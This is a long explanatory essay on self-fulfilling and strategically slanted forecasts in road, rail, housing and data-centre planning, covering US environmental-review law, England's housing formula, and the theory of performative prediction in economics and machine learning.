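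A Danish government commission on infrastructure made the same mistake as the Illinois highway agencies. *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand* (Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand, 2012) reports that the commission assumed traffic would grow at a fixed rate even where congestion had slowed driving considerably. The paper also compares two appraisals of a proposed road in congested Copenhagen, one without induced traffic and one with part of it included. Including it reduced the estimated time savings, increased the estimated environmental damage and considerably lowered the ratio of benefits to costs. In a simulation for Oslo, including induced traffic raised the number of extra lanes needed to keep traffic flowing freely, by as many as six on some roads. A planner who insists on free-flowing traffic could therefore take induced traffic as a reason to build even more.

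### Forecasts that failed

Building for a forecast does not reliably make it come true, since forecasts for completed railways have been very inaccurate. *Geographical bias in traffic forecasts*, by Næss, Flyvbjerg and Buhl, summarises a database of more than 200 large transport projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues assembled. More than nine in ten of the rail forecasts were too high, and on average the lines carried fewer than half the predicted passengers.

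Errors in road forecasts leaned less consistently in one direction. Half of the forecasts missed by more than 20%, but traffic was above the forecast about as often as below it. The comparison used traffic in the first year after opening, which leaves out most of the slower response. Næss and Andersen's 2014 article cites a study of 45 Danish roads in which induced traffic averaged 9% within a year. On the few roads with later counts, induced traffic was typically two or three times as high after four years. Some road forecasts that looked too high at first may therefore have come true later.

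Forecasts for roads that nobody built offer a better test. Nicolai (2014), in *Study Finds Traffic Forecasts Consistently Overestimating Congestion*, summarises a comparison of predicted and actual traffic in the no-build scenarios for Danish and English road projects. Forecasters had predicted too much growth in seven out of ten cases, as we would expect if the predicted traffic depended partly on the road. But the average overestimate in related work cited by Næss and colleagues was only 7%, so most of the predicted traffic appeared even without the road.

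American agencies have repeatedly forecast too much driving. Litman (2024), in *The Risks of Self-Fulfilling Travel Forecasts*, reproduces a chart of official forecasts that rise well above the driving that followed, and notes that driving per person peaked in 2004. Litman, who campaigns for less car-dependent transport, calls such forecasts self-fulfilling because agencies feel obliged to build for them. A forecast can cause some of the growth it predicts and still be too high. Suppose an agency forecasts growth of 30%, builds for it and gets 10%. If traffic would otherwise have grown by only 5%, the forecast may have caused some of the growth. Litman's chart shows that the forecasts were wrong, but not how much driving they caused.

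Some cities have also planned for growth and then shrunk. Youngstown, an Ohio steel city, had 168,000 people in 1950, and in 1951 it adopted a plan that forecast further growth. By 2000 its population had fallen to 82,000. The steel mills had closed, and more streets and sewers could not replace the jobs. In terms of Krugman's model, Youngstown had left the range in which shared expectations could decide the outcome.

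Will County has also grown more slowly so far than forecasts implied. The state's consultants predicted 1,366,456 residents in 2040, and CMAP predicted 1,217,879. The census counted 677,560 in 2010 and 696,355 in 2020.

| | Increase in Will County's population, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|
| Consultants' forecast, if growth were even over thirty years | about 230,000 |
| CMAP's forecast, if growth were even over thirty years | about 180,000 |
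| Census | 18,795 |

Growth could still speed up, but to reach the consultants' figure the county would have to add about 670,000 people between 2020 and 2040, almost doubling its population. Illinois's decision to shelve the Illiana Expressway in 2015 can't explain much of the gap by 2020, because the road had no federal approval in 2015 and would hardly have transformed the county within five years. The Interstate 355 extension had been open since 2007. Will County might have grown even less without it, but the extension did not produce growth on the scale that either forecaster expected.

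### Forecasts written to win approval

Wachs and Flyvbjerg offer a less innocent explanation for forecasts that turn out too high, which is that the forecasters wanted the projects built. Wachs argued that planners who forecast honestly may lose funding to a rival project with a more flattering forecast.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found some direct evidence that forecasts are slanted deliberately. They examined the reasons planners gave for inaccurate forecasts on 26 rail and 208 road projects. Planners named deliberately slanted forecasts as a cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Projects that drew fewer passengers than forecast also tended to cost far more than promised. Both errors made the projects look better in advance. If forecasters were simply bad at their jobs, some of their errors would probably have made projects look worse.

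Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubted that optimism could explain the pattern, since experienced forecasters ought to learn from decades of similar mistakes. But forecasts for funded projects could be too optimistic on average even if every forecaster were honest. Suppose ten teams forecast demand for ten railways, with errors in both directions, and the government funds the three with the highest forecasts. Demand for those three will probably fall short, because the government has selected some of the largest overestimates. Ruling this out would require comparing the forecasts for rejected and approved projects.

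Self-fulfilling forecasts and deliberately slanted ones should have different errors. If forecasts fulfil themselves, they should be more accurate where the government builds the project than where it does not. If planners slant them, the errors should be in whichever direction helps a project win approval, and they should shrink once funding is secure. Forecasts that cluster just above the level needed for funding could also be a sign of slanting.

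Næss and colleagues tried a test of this kind. They reasoned that planners would understate traffic on city roads, where voters dislike it, and overstate it in declining regions, where people expect a busy road to bring jobs. The European data did not show this pattern. But planners made these forecasts before the 1990s, when most European governments still wanted to build for growing traffic, so planners had little reason to understate it. The test needs repeating with roads planned after governments began trying to limit driving.

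Slanting and self-fulfilment can also occur together. A planner may exaggerate future traffic to get a road approved, and the road may then attract enough drivers to make the forecast come true. Nobody could detect the exaggeration from the traffic count, so the strongest evidence of slanting comes from railways, where passenger numbers fell short of the forecasts.

### Can an announcement attract investment on its own?

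Private investors might respond to a published plan before anything is built. *Do Plans Matter?* (Knaap, Ding and Hopkins, 2001) examined sales of vacant residential land in Washington County, Oregon, from the years before a light-rail line from Portland opened there. Plans for the line raised the value of land near the proposed stations. Similarly, McMillen and McDonald found in 2004 that house prices near the stations on Chicago's rapid-transit line to Midway Airport began to respond in about 1987, some six years before the line opened.

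These studies show that buyers look ahead, but not that they believe forecasts. A transit agency that publishes the location of a station intends to build it, and people who buy nearby are paying for a shorter journey to work. A planning office that publishes a population forecast makes no such commitment. Higher land prices also don't necessarily lead to growth. They may encourage builders to put more homes on each plot, but they may also lead owners to wait for a better offer.

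Researchers trying to isolate a forecast's effect would need a forecast that changed while plans for roads, sewers and zoning stayed the same. CMAP's latest forecast comes fairly close. It puts the 2050 population more than a million below the previous forecast, and the cut presumably differs from place to place. If forecasts influence investors directly, land prices and building applications should have weakened most where the agency cut its local figures most, after allowing for places that were already in decline. No published study seems to have tested this.

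### Electricity for data centres

Utilities in the United States now face the planners' problem on a much larger scale. A company that wants to build a data centre often asks several utilities for power, because it doesn't yet know which can supply it soonest. If each utility counts the request in full, one data centre appears several times in the national forecast. Some of the proposed data centres also have no tenant or financing.

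Data centres in Ohio requested much less electricity once they had to commit to paying for it. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they had requested, whether or not they used it, for up to twelve years. Requests to the company then fell from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Some of the lost requests may have been for genuine projects that the new terms made unprofitable, so the drop is not an exact measure of speculative requests. But a forecaster who had taken the original requests at face value would have planned for more than twice as much demand as customers were willing to pay for.

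Utilities are already building for this demand, though not always because of a forecast. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulators let Entergy build three gas-fired power stations, totalling about 2,260 megawatts, largely to supply a Meta data centre in Richland Parish. Meta had already chosen the site and agreed to buy the power, so Entergy was responding to a customer's commitment more than to a forecast. Georgia offers a clearer example of building for a forecast. That December its regulators approved almost 10,000 megawatts of new supply for Georgia Power, which expected data centres to account for most of its growth in demand.

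Such a forecast could plausibly fulfil itself. Data-centre companies want power quickly, so a utility that has built too much capacity may attract customers who would otherwise have gone to another state. The forecast would then come true for that utility without any increase in national demand, which also depends on chip supply and how much computing people will pay for. No published study appears to show that a forecast has created data-centre demand, either locally or nationally. The best case to study would be a utility whose original applicants withdrew after it had started building. If other companies then took up the power, researchers could ask where those companies would have gone without it.

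## How have planners tried to break the loop?

Governments need some estimate of the future before they build a road or a sewer, so planners can't escape the loop by refusing to forecast. American highway officials have asked for two forecasts, one with the road and one without. English transport planners have begun to choose the traffic they want and work back to what they should build. England's housing ministry stopped basing its targets on projected household growth and used the number of existing homes instead.

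### Forecasting with and without the road

The Illinois agencies used the same forecast for two different futures. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has since published *Instructions for Reviewing Travel and Land Use Forecasting Analysis in NEPA Documents* (2018), which explains to FHWA staff how to catch this mistake.

Reviewers begin by asking whether the road could change land use. That depends on whether there is land to develop, whether the road would make it easier to reach, and whether developers want to build there. A new highway through farmland beside a growing city would usually meet these conditions, while a bridge repair would not. The Federal Highway Administration suggests that reviewers presume the road will affect land use and make the project team persuade them otherwise.

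If a road is likely to change land use substantially, the team needs at least two land-use forecasts, one with the road (build) and one without it (no-build). If two routes would draw growth to different places, each needs its own build forecast. The team then runs the travel model separately on each forecast, so that the no-build traffic comes only from people who would live and work there without the road.

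One land-use forecast may serve for both cases if the team can show that the road would make little difference, for example because it only relieves a bottleneck for existing traffic or crosses an area with no land left to develop. FHWA also lets a team use a single regional forecast to establish the need for a project and discard weak alternatives early. Once the team has estimated the road's effect on growth, it must check that those decisions still hold.

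Much of the work is finding out what an existing forecast assumes. Project teams usually start from the regional planning body's figures, which may already include the road because it is in the regional plan. FHWA tells reviewers to find whoever allocated the households and jobs and ask, "did you assume the project would be built or not?"

The answer determines what the team does next. If the regional planners left the road out because the area was growing fast anyway, one forecast may be enough, though the team should explain what is driving the growth and why the road would not speed it up. If they left it out because they doubted that anyone would build it, they have made a no-build forecast, and the team needs to add a build forecast. If they included the road and placed extra jobs at its junctions, the team has to work out what the area would look like without those jobs.

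A team that doesn't ask whether a forecast already includes the planned road can compare two scenarios that both include it. Suppose the regional forecast for the invented town is 80,000 households, including the 40,000 that the trunk road would attract. The team mistakes this for a no-build forecast, adds another 40,000 for the road, and compares 80,000 households with 120,000. It should compare 40,000 with 80,000.

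The same confusion can lead planners to reject a cheaper option. In one of FHWA's examples, a team compares two extra lanes with a package of measures to run the existing road better. Its forecast assumes the lanes and the growth they would bring, and only the lanes can carry that much traffic. Before rejecting the package, the team has to test whether it would also fail without the added growth. It would, so the team may reject it. In a companion example, the team leaves the lanes out of the forecast, and both options pass.

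FHWA wants the team to record who made each traffic forecast, when, with what data and methods, and which future roads were included. It wants the same details for the regional totals, which may already include the project's effects. The record should be complete enough for a qualified analyst to reproduce the figures. If new figures arrive during the review, the team should reconsider its earlier decisions as well as update the traffic forecasts. In FHWA's hypothetical example, a team learns of slower regional growth and recommends upgrading an ordinary main road instead of building a freeway.

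The questions and answers that accompany FHWA's *Interim Guidance on the Application of Travel and Land Use Forecasting* (2018) describe compliance as "strictly voluntary". But paired forecasts would have a weakness even if they were compulsory. Only one of the two futures happens, so nobody can count the households in the other. Every conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will follow from a named action, has this problem. An agency that wants a road also has an incentive to set the no-build forecast too high, for the reasons seen in the Illinois cases.

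Paired forecasts don't stop a government from building for growth. A council told to expect 40,000 households without a new road and 80,000 with it may still build the road and get the 80,000, but it will know beforehand that it is choosing the larger town.

### What American agencies must now study

Paired forecasts once had firmer legal support. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued rules that required federal agencies to study the indirect effects of their projects. These included "growth-inducing effects", as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted in a 2007 highway case. Mandelker (2013), in *Growth-Induced Land Development Caused by Highway and Other Projects*, wrote that agencies must consider the development a highway induces. In *Senville v. Peters*, a court faulted a 1986 impact statement for a Vermont highway because it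 had not analysed these secondary effects, even though the county was already developing rapidly.

The Council's power to make these rules came from a 1977 executive order. In 2024 a panel of federal appeals judges held that an executive order could not give the Council that power (Behimer and Courchesne, *NEPA Without CEQ*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Council removed its rules that April.

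Highway, rail and transit agencies now follow the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026), which became final on 1 September 2026. The agencies dropped the terms "indirect" and "cumulative" effects and committed to considering all "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Several commenters asked for a definition of "reasonably foreseeable", but the agencies declined, saying that adding one would go beyond a technical update.

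As written, that standard could still cover housing that a road attracts. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court had already made it easier for agencies to leave such housing out. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed railway, about 88 miles long, that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had ruled that the federal board approving the line should have studied the extra drilling and refining it would encourage. All eight justices who took part decided that the board did not have to.

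The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of a separate project, even if that project is foreseeable and would not happen without the one under review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), an agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project at hand, and judges should defer to its choice of where to draw it.

The Court's example of a separate project was "a housing development that might someday be built near a highway". Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025) takes this as a sign that highway reviews may no longer have to cover the development a road encourages. But the Court also cited with approval an earlier case in which the review covered private housing that would follow a ski area on federal land, so reviews might still have to cover homes built beside a highway soon after it opens.

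Three of the eight justices preferred a narrower rule, under which an agency may ignore an effect only if it could not lawfully reject or change the project over that effect. The railway board could not lawfully have rejected the line over the oil it would carry. A highway agency probably could refuse to fund a road over the sprawl it would cause, so under the narrower rule it would have to study the sprawl. But the majority's rule binds lower courts.

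In March 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Seven County* in upholding an agency's review of a road expansion near Gulfport. The agency had considered urban sprawl, according to Bloomberg Law's *Road Expansion Project Though Mississippi Watershed Can Proceed* (2026), so the ruling doesn't show how a court would treat an agency that had ignored sprawl. In slides for transit agencies, Wagner (2026) recommends a "higher-level review of induced growth" near a new light-rail line. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) points out that agencies can also study more than the minimum.

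*Seven County* offers less protection to an agency that repeats the Illinois mistake. The ruling may let an agency leave future housing estates out of its account of a road's harms. But an agency that also counts traffic from those estates as a reason to build the road is using the growth only where it helps its case. The Court still requires an agency's decision to be reasonable and reasonably explained, and opponents could argue that this one is neither, though judges now owe the agency substantial deference.

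FHWA has not withdrawn its advice. In August 2026 the 2018 instructions were still on its website and still cited the rules that the Council had removed. FHWA's *NEPA Implementation* page also still listed the 2010 guidance that the instructions supplement, without the "superseded" label that some other documents have. Reviewers can therefore still ask what a forecast assumes about the road, but a project team that never checks has less reason to fear losing in court.

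### Choosing the outcome first

In "decide and provide", planners choose the outcome they want before they forecast how to reach it. The name contrasts this approach with "predict and provide", in which planners forecast demand and then build the capacity to meet it.

British planners usually estimate traffic from a proposed development with TRICS, a database of trips to and from existing sites. Suppose a developer wants to build 1,000 homes outside the invented town, and similar estates generate five car trips per home each day, so the planners predict 5,000 daily trips. The developer therefore widens the nearest junction and provides plenty of parking, and nobody pays for a bus. Most of the new residents drive, and the planners count 5,000 trips a day.

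Human Transit's *Decide and Provide* describes the alternative that the managers of TRICS recommended in 2021. Planners set out several credible futures, including one based on a vision of what the place could be. The council might decide it wants 3,000 car trips a day from the estate. It would then ask the developer for a frequent bus, a school within walking distance and fewer parking spaces, and leave the junction as it is. If these measures work, the forecast of 3,000 comes true, just as the forecast of 5,000 would have under the other plan.

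The *National Planning Policy Framework*, which sets out the government's planning policies for England, adopted a version of this idea in December 2024 and called it "vision-led" planning. It told planners and developers to decide what kind of place they wanted and then provide the transport to achieve it, explicitly contrasting this with predict and provide. The government published a new draft in December 2025, and the current version replaced the 2024 one in August 2026.

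The draft counted electric vehicles and car sharing as sustainable transport. The Transport Planning Society, a professional body, objected that a developer could then present charging points and a car club as a sustainable transport plan for an estate where nearly everyone still drove. The government removed both from the definition in the final version, according to the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT, 2026). The new framework also requires planners to align land-use policies with local transport plans. But CIHT worries that vague terms such as "significant movement" will let small and medium-sized developments go ahead in places where people have to drive.

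The Transport Planning Society's larger complaint was that planners had no instructions for carrying out the policy, because the government had not published its promised practice guidance on vision-led planning with the draft. The draft sometimes referred to a vision for a plan's whole area and sometimes to a vision for a single site, and it did not make clear who sets either one or when. The Society wanted the government to specify which outcomes a vision must cover, the maximum number of scenarios a developer must test, and who has the authority to agree them. Otherwise, planning inspectors would have to settle these questions one appeal at a time.

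Planners and developers were already arguing about how many scenarios to test, especially for developments affecting trunk roads, where developers could face demands for a "worst-case" traffic test alongside the vision. In the example, the worst case is probably 5,000 trips, because it is based on how people travelled on older estates. If the developer has to widen the junction in case the vision fails, driving becomes easier and the vision is more likely to fail. But the test does guard against the real danger that a bus company might cut the service after two years, leaving 1,000 households with no bus and a junction too small for their cars.

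A vision can also be as wishful as any forecast. Tom van Vuren made this objection in a comment on the Human Transit article, calling decide and provide "only a variant of Predict and Provide". Planners who have chosen a future must still predict which measures will bring it about. For example, cycle lanes alone may not persuade enough people to stop driving, and the council may also need to charge for road use. Unless the measures work, choosing 3,000 trips doesn't make 3,000 more likely than 4,000.

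Developers have a financial reason to be optimistic about car trips, since promising fewer can spare them the cost of a wider road. Wachs described the same incentive, except that here the low forecast is the one that benefits the developer. The obvious safeguard is to count the traffic after people move in and make the developer pay for further measures if there is too much. The Transport Planning Society recommends this kind of monitoring and adjustment, but it reports that councils often obtain travel plans from developers and then monitor or enforce them inconsistently.

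A failed vision is at least easy to see, because a council that plans for 3,000 trips and gets 5,000 will have queues at the junction. If the council instead plans for 5,000 and residents fill the wider road, the traffic count will match the forecast, and nobody will learn that 3,000 had been possible.

### England's housing formula

Since 2018 the English government has used a formula, the "standard method", to tell councils how many homes to plan for. The first version started from the official projection of household growth over ten years, then raised the figure where homes were expensive compared with local earnings.

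That starting point is a problem because people can't form a household without a home. If a town builds too little, young adults stay with their parents or share with friends, so the number of households grows slowly. Statisticians who extend that trend will project slow growth, and a council that relies on their projection will plan for few homes. The shortage can then continue for another ten years, even if all the calculations are correct.

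The government's planning guidance gave this circularity as a reason for the affordability adjustment, explaining that new households cannot form if they have nowhere to live. The problem became urgent in September 2018, when the Office for National Statistics published new projections for England. They showed about 159,000 extra households a year, compared with 210,000 in the projections based on 2014 data. The statisticians warned that the lower figure did not mean the country needed fewer homes, because the projections took no account of homes that people had needed but could not get.

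The housing ministry made much the same argument and told councils to keep using the 2014-based projections. It also wanted 300,000 new homes a year, and the newer projections would have made that harder. It was quite openly choosing between two official projections partly for the number of homes each would lead councils to plan. Freezing the projections also stopped further shortages from lowering the targets, but it left councils planning with figures that became more out of date every year.

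In December 2024 a new government dropped the projections altogether. The formula it adopted starts from 0.8% of the existing housing stock. Write S for the number of homes in an area, and A for the ratio of house prices to earnings, averaged over five years. Where A is above 5, the number of homes to plan for each year is

0.008 × S × [1 + 0.95 × (A − 5)/5]

When ministers changed the formula in 2024, they mainly argued that the old projections were a decade out of date, that household projections change too much from one edition to the next, and that a target based on existing housing stock would be stable and proportional to each place's size. They had also promised 1.5 million homes in five years, and the new formula raised the national total from about 305,000 homes a year to about 370,000. Circularity had been an official argument against relying on projections since at least 2018,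 but it was not the main public argument for the 2024 change.

The new formula weakens the loop, whatever the reason for it. Suppose the invented town has 40,000 homes, prices stay at ten times local earnings, and the town builds either 200 or 100 homes a year for ten years. Suppose also that the projection continues the recent rate of building.

| Homes built each year for ten years | Next annual target, using an up-to-date household projection | Next annual target, using the 2024 formula |
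|---|---|---|
| 200 | 275 | 655 |
| 100 | 138 | 640 |

A council that halves its building also halves its next target under the projection method, but reduces it by about 2% under the 2024 formula. In practice, the target under the 2024 formula might rise, because a shortage would probably push up prices and increase the affordability adjustment.

But the number of existing homes is a poor guide to how many more a place needs. Two towns with the same stock and the same prices get the same target, even if one is gaining jobs and the other is losing them. The 0.8% is also a policy choice, set slightly below the national stock's recent growth rate. Other choices in the formula redistributed the targets across the country. London's fell from about 99,000 homes a year to about 88,000 because the government abolished a 35% increase for the largest cities.

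### The loss of neutral evidence

These approaches make planners defend choices that a single official forecast would have let them present as facts about the future. A council that plans for 275 homes because of a household projection can tell angry residents that the number came from the statisticians, but a minister who sets the target at 0.8% of the housing stock has to explain why it isn't 0.6%. The council that chose 3,000 car trips has to explain why it wants people to drive less, and a highway agency with two forecasts has to admit that the road would create some of the traffic it is meant to carry.

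Human Transit argues that predict and provide was always a choice and that there was never a neutral way to predict traffic. This is right about the decision to widen a junction, which can't be settled by counting traffic. It is less convincing about the forecast itself, because whether a frequent bus would take 2,000 car trips off the road each day is a factual question. A council that treats it as a matter of values will probably get the answer wrong.

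Planners who say their forecasts are based on policy can also be at a disadvantage against people who still claim only to predict. In the Illiana case, CMAP's openly policy-based forecast lost to one that the highway agencies presented as market-driven.

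## Is there a correct forecast when the forecast changes the outcome?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could make a correct public forecast of the economy. If a forecast carried authority, businesses would act on it, and their actions would change the result. He thought this problem affected every forecast about society but not forecasts of natural events. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the modern mathematics of the problem back to him.

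Morgenstern compared the forecaster's position with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will follow him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out and get off early too, which makes Dover safe again, and so on endlessly. Planners in the town with the growth cap face the same problem because each time they correct their forecast, the town's response makes it wrong again.

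The best-known replies came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could come true even though people react to it. Their example was a commodity's price, which depends on the price producers expect. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which may lead voters to switch to the predicted winner or to the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds to the prediction without sudden jumps.

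### Crossing the diagonal

Suppose the invented town has room for at most 100,000 households. A square graph can show the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting number of households on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100 (in thousands). Every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right represents a forecast that comes true.

The town's reaction function, R, can be drawn as a curve from the left edge of the graph to the right edge. The curve must start on or above the diagonal, because the town can't have fewer than 0 households, and end on or below it, because the town can't have more than 100,000. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

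Let h(f) = R(f) − f, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. Then h(0) is at least 0 and h(100) is at most 0. If R is continuous, so is h, and h must equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 100, because a continuous function can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. At that forecast R(f) = f, so the forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several numbers at once, such as a forecast for each of thirty suburbs.

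The growth cap breaks the assumption of continuity. As the forecast reaches 60, the outcome drops from 80 to 40, so the pencil leaves the paper above the diagonal and lands below it. Suppose the council instead tightened the cap gradually, starting at a forecast of 55 and finishing at 65:

R(f) = 80 − 4(f − 55) for f between 55 and 65

A forecast of 60,000 households would now bring exactly that many. Grunberg (1986) argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

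Households come in whole numbers, so no real reaction function is continuous. If each extra household in the forecast changes the outcome by only a few households, some forecast will still be correct to within a few. But if one extra household triggers a growth cap, the outcome may change so much that no forecast is close to correct.

A jump doesn't always prevent a correct forecast. The town that builds its road at a forecast of 60 also has a jump, from 40 to 80, yet forecasts of 40 and 80 both come true. If outcomes never fall as the forecast rises, every jump is upwards. The curve still has to get from above the diagonal to below it, and since an upward jump can't take it there, it must cross the diagonal at some point. Knaster and Tarski proved a much more general theorem of this kind. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) uses that theorem instead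 of continuity in a design for AI oracles. Heitzig thinks the main difficulty is having too many self-consistent answers, since somebody then has to choose among them.

A continuous response can still leave more than one correct forecast. If the road-building council widened the road gradually as the forecast rose from 55 to 65, the town would still have correct forecasts at 40 and 80, and would gain another at 60. The argument also doesn't depend on which town is better to live in, so the only correct forecast could be one that produces a town with a severe housing shortage.

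### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events "turn out to be those of private predictions". Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their forecaster needs to know exactly how people will react to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. If builders only half believe it, they will respond less and the outcome will be different. A correct forecast can therefore exist even if no forecaster finds it.

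Uncertainty can also mean that no correct forecast exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continues Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

But publishing a forecast can also make prediction easier. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If everybody is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public prediction can exist even when no correct private one does. In the overlap of Krugman's model, for example, where beliefs decide the outcome, a planner could make either outcome happen by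 announcing it if everyone trusted the planner, so the planner's main problem would be credibility.

### A town that settles at 50,000

Planners who don't know the reaction function could try to find a correct forecast by trial and error. Suppose they take the number of households that followed their last forecast and publish it as the next one. In thousands of households, the town responds like this:

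outcome = 20 + 0.6 × forecast + noise

The noise stands for recessions, factory closures and other events whose effects average out to zero. Without it, a forecast of 20 leads to an outcome of 32. The planners then publish 32 and get 39.2, and publish 39.2 and get 43.5. The forecasts approach 50, because a forecast of 50 leads to an outcome of 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. Each forecast is 0.6 times as far from 50 as the one before, so the distance shrinks from 30 to 18, then to 10.8 and 6.5.

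If the planners waited twenty years for each outcome, this process would take seven rounds, or 140 years, to get within 1,000 households of 50,000. Real planners revise their forecasts every few years, but by then most of the response to the previous forecast hasn't happened yet.

Now suppose the coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.6. Starting at 20, the planners see 44, then 72.8, then 107.4. Each time they raise the forecast to match the last outcome, the next outcome rises by more. If the town has room for only 100,000 households, growth stops once every field is filled, and a forecast of 100,000 comes exactly true.

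With a coefficient above 1, planners can miss a correct forecast even if they start close to it. If the outcome is −10 + 1.2 × forecast, then 50 is again correct. But planners who begin at 51 will publish 51.2 and then 51.4, while those who begin at 49 will publish 48.8 and then 48.6. A strongly negative coefficient has a similar effect. In the town with the gradual growth cap, where the coefficient near 60 is −4, planners who started at 61 would soon alternate between 40 and 80.

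Once the forecast has settled at 50, its accuracy is no evidence that the town would have reached 50,000 households without it. In each of the following towns, a forecast of 50 comes true:

| How the town responds (thousands of households) | Outcome if planners publish 50 | Outcome if planners publish 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, whatever the forecast | 50 | 50 |
| 20 + 0.6 × forecast | 50 | 38 |
| 5 + 0.9 × forecast | 50 | 32 |

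Planners who published 50 every time would see the same record in all three towns, apart from the noise. They could have learned more from their early mistakes. When the forecast rose from 20 to 32, the outcome rose from 32 to 39.2. Dividing the outcome's increase of 7.2 by the forecast's increase of 12 gives the coefficient of 0.6. This works only if the noise is small and nothing else changed in between. Once the forecasts settle, planners can measure their influence only by publishing a number they expect to be wrong, or by finding similar towns that received different forecasts for some unrelated reason.

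### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning and gave it the name used in that field. The paper considers a model that makes a separate prediction for each of many people or places, rather than a single forecast. If a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant has a high risk of default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Applicants may also change what the model measures, for example by closing some of their credit accounts.

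The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D, gives for each θ the distribution of data that would result if people acted on that model's predictions. It corresponds to the town's reaction function, but describes a whole population rather than one count. Like that function, it stays fixed over time, so using the same model twice produces the same distribution.

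A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ predicts a data point z, for example by the square of the error. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it predicts the data it produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining it on those data would give the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

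Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a developer collects while using one never give a reason to change it. This makes stability easy to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to check that a model is optimal, a developer has to know how every other model would have performed on the data collected while using it. Planners who want to know whether they published the best forecast likewise need to know what would have been built under every other forecast.

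In the town that settles at 50,000, a forecast of 50,000 is stable and optimal, provided the noise doesn't depend on what the planners publish. The town with the sudden growth cap has no stable forecast, but a forecast of 60,000 is optimal there because no other forecast has a smaller error.

Perdomo and colleagues show how stable and optimal models can differ with an example about biased coins, which also works for plots of land. Suppose planners publish the chance that a builder will develop each plot. They give roadside plots a chance of 0.5 + θ, and builders develop a share of them equal to

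0.7 + 0.25θ

For the other plots, the published chance is 0.5 − θ and the developed share is 0.3 − 0.25θ. The stable value of θ is 0.267, at which planners give roadside plots a 76.7% chance and builders develop 76.7% of them. At the optimal value, 0.4, planners give roadside plots a 90% chance and builders develop only 80% of them, yet the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it pushes the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

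### When retraining settles

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining their model, much as the planners kept publishing the latest count. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this leads to a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition depends on

- ε, the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit
- β, the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit
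- γ, the least that the loss curves upwards around its lowest point

Retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point if ρ = εβ/γ is less than 1. To see why, take two models whose parameters are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slope of the loss differs by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, its lowest point shifts by at most βεd/γ, or ρd. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most ρ, which shrinks it towards zero.

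If the town's planners use half the squared error as their loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.6. This gives ρ = 0.6, the factor by which their error shrank each time.

When influence is weak, the stable model is also nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how fast the loss itself changes as the data move. But retraining can fail if any of the conditions for convergence is not met. If the loss is a straight line, so that γ is 0, retraining can flip between two extreme models forever, no matter how weakly people respond.

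The condition on ε often fails in practice. School counsellors may give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and doctors may treat patients whose predicted risk is above a cut-off. A tiny change in the prediction can then change what happens to the pupil or patient, just as one extra household in the forecast can get the town's road built.

### Being right on average

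Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can efficiently find self-consistent predictions even if a small change in a prediction can cause a jump in how people respond. Perdomo requires the predictions to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the pupils given a 70% chance of graduating do graduate. The forecaster can also require calibration within groups of pupils, such as those at one school.

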